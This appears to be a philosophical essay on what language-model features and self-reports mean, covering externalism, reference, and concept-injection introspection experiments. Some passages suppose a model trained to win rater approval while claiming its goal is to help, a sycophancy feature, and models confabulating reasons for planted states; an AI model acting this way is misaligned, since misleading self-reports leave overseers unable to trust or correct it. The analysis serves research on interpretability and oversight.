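Structural matches of this kind are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even a close match with the right domain can leave open which label is correct for each state. In a colour experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers rotated the space of colours by 90 degrees, which preserves the relations between the colours but moves each one to a new place.

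Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating one reality. The evidence is that inputs represented similarly in one model tend to be represented similarly in others. This pattern could hold without showing what any of the models' states are about. They also cite a later analysis which found that larger models provide more opportunities for chance correlations, and that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for this.

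Structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this into two requirements. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. In one experiment, researchers extracted the vector that a model adds when it moves from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" tended to produce "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The second requirement is harder to establish because patterns in language match patterns in the world. The model may rely on a match between its internal states and the way people use colour words, and the match with the colours themselves may be a side effect.

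Williams proposes a test for cases where the real pairs of countries and capitals differ from the pairs that most often occur together. For example, people often mention Australia with Sydney, although its capital is Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either set of pairs and see which adjustment helps the model more. In a 2023 experiment close to this one, researchers pushed activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the countries. But the researchers didn't try the adjustment based on co-occurrence, and they scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

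### Conceptual role

It is hard to see what could cause a state to represent the number seven, or democracy. According to conceptual-role theories, such states get their content from what the system infers from them and how they combine with other states. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. The network learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by moving around it. On a conceptual-role theory, "nine" is the right label for one of its states because that state combines with the others as nine combines with other numbers in clock arithmetic.

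Researchers get evidence of what a feature in a language model does by amplifying or suppressing it and seeing what changes. One Gemma-2 feature is active on business and competition but makes the model write about war. Its label would be "business" on a theory based only on what activates the feature, and "war" on a theory based only on its effects.

Chalmers observes that theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts, whereas theories based on use work better for abstract concepts but often leave the content indeterminate. Many philosophers now combine the two. A combined theory would suit labelling features from both their inputs and their effects, but it would need a rule for when the two support different labels.

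Conceptual-role theories also have trouble explaining how a feature refers to a particular thing in the world. The water features of the twin models on Earth and Twin Earth play identical roles, so if role alone fixes content, neither feature is about H₂O in particular. Externalists will want content to depend partly on something outside the network.

### A theory of content for AI systems

*Making AI Intelligible* offers an externalist theory designed for machines. Cappelen and Dever develop it through the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons, and lets her watch the calculation, but neither answers her question. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for the answer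 there to examining a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable.

Cappelen and Dever look to SmartCredit's training for what fixes the content of its output, using Saul Kripke's account of names. In Kripke's account, someone introduces a name for a thing, and later speakers pick it up intending to use it as the people they heard it from did. SmartCredit never named anything and has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever argue that these details are peculiar to humans, as are many others in existing externalist theories. They remove such details while keeping enough of the theory for it to remain informative. For SmartCredit, the scoring of its outputs against files that people had marked "high risk" or "low risk" takes the place of the naming and anchors its output to the property of being high risk.

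The disjunction problem reappears in the training files. Suppose a programmer wrongly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk. The programmer may have trained SmartCredit on the property of being high risk, or on that of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. Cappelen and Dever consider one rule that anchors the system to the property the marked cases actually share, and another that anchors it to the property the programmer meant to mark.

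The choice between these rules matters for probes. If all the angry passages in a training set have exclamation marks, the first rule may not settle whether the probe's output means "angry" or "has exclamation marks". Under the second rule, the output means "angry", so a response to a calm passage with exclamation marks is an error.

The way the system was scored may matter as well. With *L* as the probability SmartCredit gives that a person is high risk, and *A* as 1 or 0 according to the file, two common penalties for a single case are:

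$$\text{Brier}=(L-A)^2,\qquad \text{log-loss}=-\big[A\log L+(1-A)\log(1-L)\big]$$

If a person is high risk and SmartCredit lowers its probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent and the log-loss penalty by 50 per cent. Log-loss therefore discourages confident errors more. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes many such errors about bitcoin speculators. They suppose that its output would mean "high risk" under a theory of content based on the Brier score, but "bitcoin speculator, or high risk and not a bitcoin speculator" under one based on log-loss.

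To choose between the theories, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson. Suppose Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about her character, which are all false of her but happen to be true of a stranger in New Zealand. An interpreter who wanted to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible would take them to be about the stranger. Williamson thinks the interpreter should maximise Alex's knowledge, which favours taking the beliefs to be about Bea, because Alex can see that she is in front of him. Cappelen and Dever instead maximise the interpreter's knowledge, because they think people ascribe content to AI systems in order to learn from those systems.

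By this principle, the best reading of SmartCredit depends on where and how people use it. If many applicants are bitcoin speculators, the longer reading makes more of its classifications true. If few are, "high risk" is more informative. The bank's lending policy matters too. It seems to follow that the same output could mean different things at two banks running identical, identically trained copies of SmartCredit. This is a serious drawback for a solution to the disjunction problem. A bank could also make a false output true by changing its policy, without any change to the system or the applicant.

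Cappelen and Dever apply the theory only to outputs and leave internal states for later work. Nobody marked passages to train the Golden Gate feature, so it has no obvious counterpart to the files that anchor SmartCredit.

Cappelen and Dever also consider whether engineers need content at all. If a network blinks at photographs of stop signs, its blinks could be useful evidence of stop signs without meaning anything. They reply by asking what makes the network a stop sign detector. Training shows only that it responds to some property *S* that most of the positive photographs had and most of the negative ones lacked. A few strips of tape, or a change to the pixels too faint for people to see, can make it fail on an obvious stop sign. Without an account of content, we can't even call this a misclassification, since the network may have tracked *S* perfectly. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that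 a theory good enough to explain what the network reliably detects would be very close to a theory of content.

Testing is more useful than the reply suggests, because success on thousands of new photographs is a good reason to expect success on similar ones, whatever *S* may be. That is enough for many uses of feature labels, such as monitoring that only has to raise an alarm when a model is deceiving someone. A developer claiming that the model has mistaken one thing for another needs more, because that claim requires a difference between what a state responds to and what it is about.

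### Whether interpretability presupposes externalism

The methods of interpretability research presuppose neither internalism nor externalism, although Cappelen and Dever complain that they presuppose internalism. The methods do rely on inputs, but an internalist can treat those inputs as evidence of a feature's content.

The usual externalist account also fits a text-only model poorly, because Putnam's Oscar drinks water and swims in it, while the model receives only the word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that there is still a causal chain, since cats cause text about cats and that text causes activations. They also point out that a barometer reading can represent a coming storm without either causing the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. These are reasonable defences of the view that a text-only model's features could be about cats. But a researcher who labels a feature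 "cats" after reading the passages that activate it has examined only the link between text and activations.

Interventions fit externalism even less closely. A researcher who amplifies a feature and reads the resulting text is studying the feature's effects. Those effects are the main evidence for a conceptual-role theory, which an internalist can hold.

Chalmers suggests that interpreters who lack facts about the environment can use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". He thinks most explanations of what a model does would lose little by this.

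### From a label to a belief or desire

A correct label would still not settle what kind of state the feature is. The same study of Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The feature may therefore reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than represent anything. Other features, such as one for code being unsafe, seem closer to whole propositions, and some might correspond to attitudes like uncertainty.

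Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because they are attitudes to whole propositions. A list of active concepts such as *kill* and *humans* doesn't reveal the proposition. Chalmers describes one attempt to recover it. One probe finds names in a model's activations, another finds countries, and a third determines which name belongs with which country. The result is a simple proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for types of statement that researchers specify in advance.

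Identifying the attitude is harder. To train a probe for what a model takes to be true, researchers can compare its activations with known facts, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. Probes of Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves, recovered the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. Chalmers thinks this makes a fairly strong case that the model represents the board as being a certain way. Researchers have no similar set of known facts about what a model wants, so it isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals.

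On the principle Chalmers relies on, a system desires *p* roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. Whether a state counts as a desire in this sense depends on the system's other states and its behavior across many situations, so a label based on the passages that activate a feature can't establish that it does. Chalmers allows that language models may lack beliefs and desires in the full human sense. He proposes looser counterparts that don't require a mind, which even a thermostat has when it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70.

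He also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a person's belief, even while asleep, that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights. A model could therefore have a standing goal that no feature reveals on the inputs a researcher tries.

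## What a model's words mean when it describes itself

A developer who can't find a model's standing goals among its features may ask the model about them. The answer comes in ordinary English, such as "my goal is to help", and nobody can check it without knowing what it means. Social externalists hold that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on how other people use them. On this view, when a model describes itself as "curious", the word doesn't stand for a state just because that state usually leads the model to produce it.

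### The arthritis case

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Burge describes a man with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it stiffens the joints. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. When his doctor tells him this, he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh (*Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He had a false belief about arthritis, even though he only partly understood what arthritis is.

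Burge then keeps the man's body, history and sensations the same but changes how his community uses the word. Doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople now apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. When he tells his doctor "I have arthritis in my thigh", the sentence is now true.

In the last step, Burge judges that this second man has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word he learned stands for a wider class of ailments. The two men are alike on the inside but believe different things. The only relevant difference here is in how other people talk, whereas in the Twin Earth case it was the liquid in the lakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that arguments of this type rely on the fact that people can think about things without knowing everything about them.

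An internalist can reply that the first man had his own concept, which also covered ailments in the thigh, and that what he meant was true. But if so, the doctor never contradicted him, and it is hard to see why the man accepted the correction. Some philosophers accept Burge's verdict about the man's words but resist it for his thoughts. The verdict about words is enough for self-reports, because the developer has to interpret the model's words whether or not the model has thoughts.

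Like the patient, a model that learned "curious" from human writing could use the word with its ordinary meaning, understand that meaning only in part, and apply the word to itself wrongly. But the patient belongs to a community of speakers, and philosophers dispute whether a model's words get their meaning in the same way.

### Whether a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that language models' words may refer. They compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a logic student called Luke texts it after reading a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. The ants' trail means nothing, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, even though the only substantial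 thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. They conclude that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of its natural history, the chain of causes that leads from Peano through other people's use of his name to the sentence Luke read.

A model trained on that sentence receives the name with the same history. Sceptics object that a model has only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol cannot determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have histories, which can fix reference even for a speaker who has no access to those histories. They think the question is whether a model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. They leave this open, but suggest that a person called Izzy, whose only contact with the world since birth has been a screen of text, would belong once he could converse on it. The example is persuasive partly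 because we take for granted that Izzy has a mind. Most readers will assume, for instance, that he wants to get out when he writes "Get me out of here!"

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that we can't infer what a word refers to from its history. He says an explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O should cite something that distinguishes H₂O from the alternatives. The word's history distinguishes H₂O from XYZ, which played no part in how the word came about, but not from oxygen, which was in all the water in that history. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because what chemists count as water varies with the experiment, so something must determine which of their uses matter.

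Ostertag thinks Mandelkern and Linzen leave out Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a name as the people they heard it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't have this intention, and so starts a new use of the name. Ostertag doubts that models have such intentions, but he accepts that if they do, or if reference doesn't require them, a model's words could in principle refer.

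The oxygen objection succeeds against the view that history alone fixes reference, and adding Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to keep a word's reference doesn't answer it. A pupil who intends to use "water" as the teacher did takes on whatever reference the word already had. If the teacher's word didn't refer to H₂O rather than oxygen, the pupil's doesn't either. "Water" and "oxygen" differ partly because people use them differently, for instance when they talk about drinking water and breathing oxygen, and a model's use of the words differs in the same way.

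In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch reject the requirement to defer to experts or to the community. The world's leading authority on arthritis may speak only Mandarin, and then she has no say over what the English word "arthritis" means. People who regard religious gurus as the experts on arthritis and ignore doctors still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. They also deny that Burge relied on deference. He simply stipulated that the word had another meaning in the second community.

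Cappelen and Deutsch argue against Kripke with the example of Alfred the Anarchist, who defers to nobody and has trained himself never to intend to use a name as others do. A neighbour tells him that the noise at night comes from her new baby, Alpha. When Alfred then complains that Alpha screams too much, he is plainly complaining about the baby. If someone objects that Alfred still defers in practice, Cappelen and Deutsch reply that they can stipulate that he avoids any behaviour proposed as the mark of deference. This reply is too easy, because a man who avoided everything involved in following other people's usage might no longer be using the name at all. Alfred also has many other intentions, such as to complain about the baby, so the example doesn't show that a system with no intentions could refer.

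Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that intentions are necessary for meaning and that models lack them. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. She has still said something false, so her intention helped determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to many possible languages.

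Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models having the right intentions is weaker. They point out that "bat" enters a model as the same numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket, but the network then replaces those numbers with others that reflect the surrounding words, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. They also argue that any set of such numbers has many possible interpretations. But this is the general question of what gives an internal state its content, and not every answer to it excludes networks. By their own account, Sita implicitly intends to say that a flying mammal is in the window if her thought that one is there explains her words. A model might meet a similar condition if it had internal states with content and those states explained its output.

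Grindrod proposes that models can use words meaningfully without such intentions. He borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers in a naming practice. Producers deal directly with the thing named and add information about it, and consumers rely on that information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers too. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

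### Old words and new names

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), distinguish words a model has learned from names it makes up. In their example, a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier by accident. The copy still refers to Shakespeare because its words derive their reference from the original. Unlike a photocopier, a model also produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can be meaningful if the words derive their reference from the training text and the process that combines them is sensitive to whether that text is intelligible. The process meets this second condition because a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

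Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this sensitivity is not to meaning, because training would produce the same weights and output if people used the same strings with different meanings. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the strings on the page meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. An externalist would expect the same output, since the twin models on Earth and Twin Earth produce identical text about different liquids.

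Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to make up a name for a historical figure of its choice and describe that person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but its reference can't come from the training text if nobody there used the name for him. On the standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing.

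Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the user who wrote the prompt or the reader could supply the intention instead. They think the name would still refer if a random process generated the same prompt, which counts against the user. As for the reader, people could learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before rain, but the frog wouldn't have used an English word.

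They conclude that the new names are some evidence that models have intentions. This fits interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They also have some sympathy for the opposite response, that learned words in a model's output have meaning but not invented names. "Curious", "goal" and "help" are all learned words, so the case for their having public meaning doesn't depend on whether models have intentions.

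The photocopier comparison fits the word "I" less well. In a photocopied diary, "I" refers to the person who wrote the diary, so if a model's "I am curious" were a copy in the same sense, it would be about some human author. But English also has a rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, which is the model if a model can count as a speaker. Developers who treat the sentence as a self-report rely on that rule.

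### Self-reports as claims that can be false

Suppose a model tends to produce "I am curious" when it is uncertain which token comes next, but nothing else about it resembles curiosity. For example, it doesn't look for missing information when it has the chance, or return to a question it left open. Its report is false, like the patient's report about his thigh, because "curious" has its public meaning, roughly *wanting to find something out*. The report would be true if "curious" were a private code for uncertainty about the next token.

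On the private reading, "curious" would stand for whatever state produced it, so every sincere use would be correct, just as a feature that represented whatever activated it could never misrepresent anything. If the word has its public meaning, people other than the model can work out what would make the report true and look for evidence. Suppose training has left a model aiming for answers that raters will approve of, even when those answers don't help the user. Its statement "my goal is to help" is then false, and reinterpreting "help" as the model's word for winning approval would not make it true.

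Philosophers who disagree about the role of intentions in meaning agree that speakers can't make a word mean whatever they choose. Cappelen and Deutsch remark that a man can't make "dog" mean *cat* simply by wanting it to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think intentions are essential, give the example of "boot", which in Britain can mean the storage space of a car. Sita can't use it that way among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

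A false report can still be useful. The patient didn't have arthritis in his thigh, but something was wrong with it, and his complaint gave the doctor a reason to examine it. Similarly, a model might reliably say "I am curious" when it is in some state other than curiosity. Lederman and Mahowald mention the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between linguistic meaning and natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. A developer could learn that "I am curious" naturally means that the model is highly uncertain, and use the sentence to detect that uncertainty without counting the sentence as true.

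A self-report may also be neither clearly true nor clearly false when the public meaning of a word doesn't settle whether it applies to the model's state. "Curious" raises a problem like Ostertag's about oxygen. People have historically applied the word to people and other animals, and that history alone doesn't determine whether it covers anything that seeks information in the right way or only creatures with feelings. "Goal" is less restricted in ordinary use, since people readily talk about the goal of a chess program. Instead of asking whether the model is curious, the developer would do better to ask something narrower, such as whether it will look up a fact that it doesn't need for the task.

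If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the report has no meaning of its own, so it can't even be false. They say it seems meaningful because readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call this apparent meaning ersatz meaning. A developer could still do much of the same checking, because readers supply the public meaning, and the developer can test whether the claim they would naturally take from the sentence is true of the model. But on this view the developer couldn't accuse the model of lying about its goals, because the model wouldn't have asserted anything.

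Some of a model's states may have no established word, whereas a doctor can at least look for a patient's diagnosis in a medical dictionary. The nearest English word would misdescribe such a state, but the model could instead describe it by its causes and effects, as people do with an unfamiliar pain.

A model could also make up a name for one of its states, which raises Lederman and Mahowald's problem again and makes it harder. Readers can identify Marion Starlight because the description fits a man they can look up. If a model calls a state "zeel" without describing it, readers can't tell which state the model means, or whether it uses the word for the same state the next day. Researchers might connect the word to a direction in the activations by recording what is active whenever the model uses it, but this would also give the word a public use.

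### Whether repeated use could change the meaning

Public meanings can change without anyone deciding that they should. Cappelen and Deutsch discuss "Madagascar", which became the name of the island after Marco Polo and others misunderstood what local speakers used it for. A defender of the model could argue that "curious" is undergoing a similar change. Suppose a widely used model produces "I am curious" in many conversations, always in the same internal state, and the people who talk to it learn what to expect when they read the sentence. After enough of this, "curious" might gain a second sense that applies to models, as "memory" did for computers, and a report that was false in the old sense would be true in the new one.

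Grindrod's account allows for this. He says that consumers can change a naming practice if they have enough influence, and that models could too. But repetition alone is not enough. The patient could have called his thigh complaint "arthritis" every day for thirty years and still have been wrong, because nobody else took up his use. The new sense would also need a fairly stable state to stand for. If the model produced the sentence in many unrelated states, users could not learn to associate it with any one of them.

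Why the model keeps producing the sentence also matters. On Ruth Millikan's theory of language, as Grindrod describes it, a word has a function because people keep reproducing it for an effect that benefits both speaker and hearer. If "I am curious" persists in a model's output because users find it charming and training rewards charming replies, then its function is to please users, and on Millikan's theory that is no reason to think it has come to report an internal state.

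Even a successful change would give the word another public meaning, since users would have learned the new sense, dictionaries might list it, and the model could still apply it wrongly. The stronger claim, that the word has a new meaning for the model alone, requires an internalist theory on which a word's role in the model's own processing fixes its meaning. Such a theory could be useful for prediction, since it would group the model's uses of "curious" by the states behind them. But the model also uses the word about people. If the word had a separate meaning in self-reports, "the user is curious and so am I" would rely on two senses of "curious", and defenders of the theory should be able to find signs that the model treats the word as ambiguous.

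One could also ask the model what it means, or correct it, as the doctor corrected the patient. If it accepts that curiosity involves wanting to find something out and withdraws its report, it appears to have been using the word with its public meaning. This is weak evidence, because models often agree with a user who contradicts them, whether or not the user is right.

### Labels in the same language

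Feature labels are in English too, and they have public meanings for the same reasons. If nothing a model produces has meaning, labels written by a model have none either, at least until researchers adopt them as their own descriptions. So anyone who dismisses self-reports as meaningless on this ground can't take model-written labels at face value.

A dispute is merely verbal when the two sides agree on the facts and differ only in how they use a word. If a label and a self-report conflict over "curiosity" and both are in public English, we need evidence that one side has departed from ordinary usage before we can say that the researcher and the model mean different things by the word and are both right. The conflict over Llama's feature for contrasts is real, because its two descriptions have different meanings in ordinary English.

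A feature's label and a model's self-report can use the same word to describe different things. The label "curiosity" usually indicates that the feature is active on text about curiosity, whereas "I am curious" is a claim about the model's own condition. As with Chalmers's example of sycophancy, the model could be curious while the feature was inactive. The label and the self-report could then both be true, with each word in its ordinary sense.

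A researcher can check whether a disagreement is only about a word by restating it without that word. Suppose a model reports that its goal is to help, and a researcher who has studied its features says that its goal is to win approval. The researcher can compare the model's prediction with their own about what the model would do when an honest answer would benefit the user but earn a poor rating. If the predictions differ, the disagreement is about the model, but if they match in every such case, it may only be about the word "help".

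## Whether self-reports are caused by the states they describe

A model's self-report is useful as a measurement only if the state it describes affects what the model says. Training can produce the sentence "my goal is to help" whatever the model's own states are like, so the sentence can have its ordinary English meaning, and even be true, without being much evidence about the model. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct when the temperature is 20 degrees, but it can't be used to find out the temperature.

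### What counts as introspection

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), whom Lindsey quotes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. A thermometer rusted in place fails the second condition even when its reading is correct. But suppose a model preoccupied with bread mentions it in five answers in a row, rereads them and reports the preoccupation. The preoccupation caused the answers and the answers caused the report, so the report meets the definition, although anyone with the transcript could have written it.

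Song and colleagues (2025) argue that introspection must give the model an advantage over an outsider. They define an introspective process as one that yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that needs no more computation and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. The condition about special knowledge presumably excludes a researcher who has already trained a probe for the state, since reading a probe takes far less computation than generating a sentence. This definition is the more useful one for a developer, who already has the transcript and wants to know whether asking the model adds any information.

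Lindsey also prefers it, and sets four conditions of his own. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, the influence must not run through text the model has already written, and the model must have registered the state before putting it into words. To see how a report could fail the last condition, suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it naturally would, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is accurate and the state caused it, but the model had not registered the state as a thought about love. Lindsey concedes that his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this condition.

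### Concept injection

Researchers can test for a causal link by changing a state while leaving the text alone. In concept injection, they add a steering vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey made the vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the activations as the model was about to answer the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracting its average activations for the same request about other words. The model then read a message explaining that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. From just before the question until the end of the answer, he changed the activation *h* at one layer *ℓ*:

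$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_c$$

Here *v* is the vector for the concept *c*, and *α* is the strength of the injection, which is zero on control trials. The model was asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Since the prompt is the same on every trial, a consistent difference between injection trials and controls must come from the injection.

Lindsey tried this on nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, did best. With the injection about two thirds of the way through the network and at the best strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and Lindsey calls failure the norm. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. To succeed, a model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because a model that had already written "bread"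 could have inferred the injection from its own text. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" did not produce more "yes" answers.

The judge, another language model, marks answers by comparing them with the word the researcher used to build the steering vector. Lindsey acknowledges that a vector may carry other meanings for the model. He built one by subtracting activations for ordinary text from activations for text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting. This seems a fair success, but the experiment cannot determine whether the vector stands for shouting, in which case the model's answer was better than the researcher's label, or for capital letters, in which case the model interpreted it loosely.

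Lindsey also injected vectors pointing in the opposite direction. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as the originals, and named things like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what the opposite of the vector for bread represents, for example, so we can't check these answers. He suspects that the model was confabulating, which is plausible.

The vector comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may simply push the model to say "bread", as the stimulated neurons did with "love". A model with thousands of words to choose from would rarely hit on "bread" by luck, but this other possible explanation makes the agreement between the report and the label weaker evidence for both. The model's "yes" is harder to explain away, since a push towards the word "bread" is not obviously a push towards saying that someone has injected a thought.

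A planted state can also cause a false report. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researcher forces the model's answer to be an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say it. The model usually answers that it was an accident. If the researcher injects the vector for bread into the activations before the forced word, Opus 4.1 is more likely to say that it meant the word, and it makes up a reason. Injecting the vector afterwards has no such effect, so the report depends on an earlier state. But the report still seems false, because the researcher supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

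### Detection without content

Follow-up studies have used open models, whose activations anyone can edit. Lederman and Mahowald, who concluded that models can detect an injection without reliably naming the injected concept, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts, each at many layers and strengths, for a total of about 88,000 injections.

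| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These rates average over strengths and leave out incoherent answers. With only 30 controls, a model that gave false alarms 5 per cent of the time would still give none about a fifth of the time. This uncertainty hardly matters for Qwen, because its detection rate is above 50 per cent at the best layer.

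When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen, about three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept. If Qwen could partly read a concept such as "algorithms", its wrong guesses should be related words such as "computers". Its other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects something unusual and then fills in a default. Qwen does seem to treat "apple" as a default, giving it a 97 per cent probability when asked simply to name a word. But Llama gives "apple" only 0.01 per cent and gives "cloud" a higher probability, and "apple" was still its most common wrong guess, so the default can't be the whole explanation.

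The wrong guesses show no relation to the injected concepts partly because of how they were graded. Lederman and Mahowald told the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "hamburger" would pass for "food". "Computers" would presumably have passed for "algorithms", and the guesses left over were bound to look unrelated. This criticism doesn't apply to the low rates of correct naming, which already include the near misses, or to the large number of "apple" guesses.

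Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change naming without changing detection. They replaced the model's original reply to the instructions, "Ok", with the name of the concept, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. With the injection at Qwen's layer 35, correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, because the word gave the model a better guess than "apple". The largest rise in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. There were still no false alarms without an injection, so the odd word alone was not enough to make either model report tampering.

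They next stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its answer. Detection barely changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90. This suggests that the model settles on "yes" early and that continued steering during the answer leads it to name the concept. However, mentions did not fall significantly at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Qwen's detection looks most like introspection on their other tests.

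The timing of the answers fits the same explanation. Qwen often answered "yes" with its first token. Its wrong guesses about what was injected came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. If the model identified the content when it detected the injection, we would not expect correct answers to take longer. The delay makes sense if steering has to push the model away from its default answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to the account by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson of how people explain their own behaviour.

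Their controls give some reason to doubt even that the model detects the injection. When they injected concepts into a model and asked whether *another* model had received an injection, at many layers it said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, where this rate was low, Qwen still claimed to feel that it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and agreed in 16 per cent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injection in itself more often than any of these, so the controls don't account for all of its "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald had earlier taken the gap between answers about itself and answers about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this when they found that the question about the other model was also much longer, and that the model also rarely said "yes" to equally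 long questions about itself.

### How the network produces a "yes"

Part of the mechanism is known for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this model detected about 39 per cent of injections at its best setting, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues traced the answer to features they call gates, which by default push the model to say "no". An injection activates many earlier features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say "yes". When they reset the leading gates to their usual activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They measured naming separately, by writing the start of the answer for the model, up to "The thought is about". Resetting the gates reduced correct naming less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

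This supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection and naming are largely separate, but it complicates the claim that detection is insensitive to content. Some of the features that suppress the gates are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds when the injected concept is granite. (That description is itself a feature label and may be wrong.) The detection mechanism may therefore carry information about which concept was injected, even if that information doesn't reach the model's report that it detected something.

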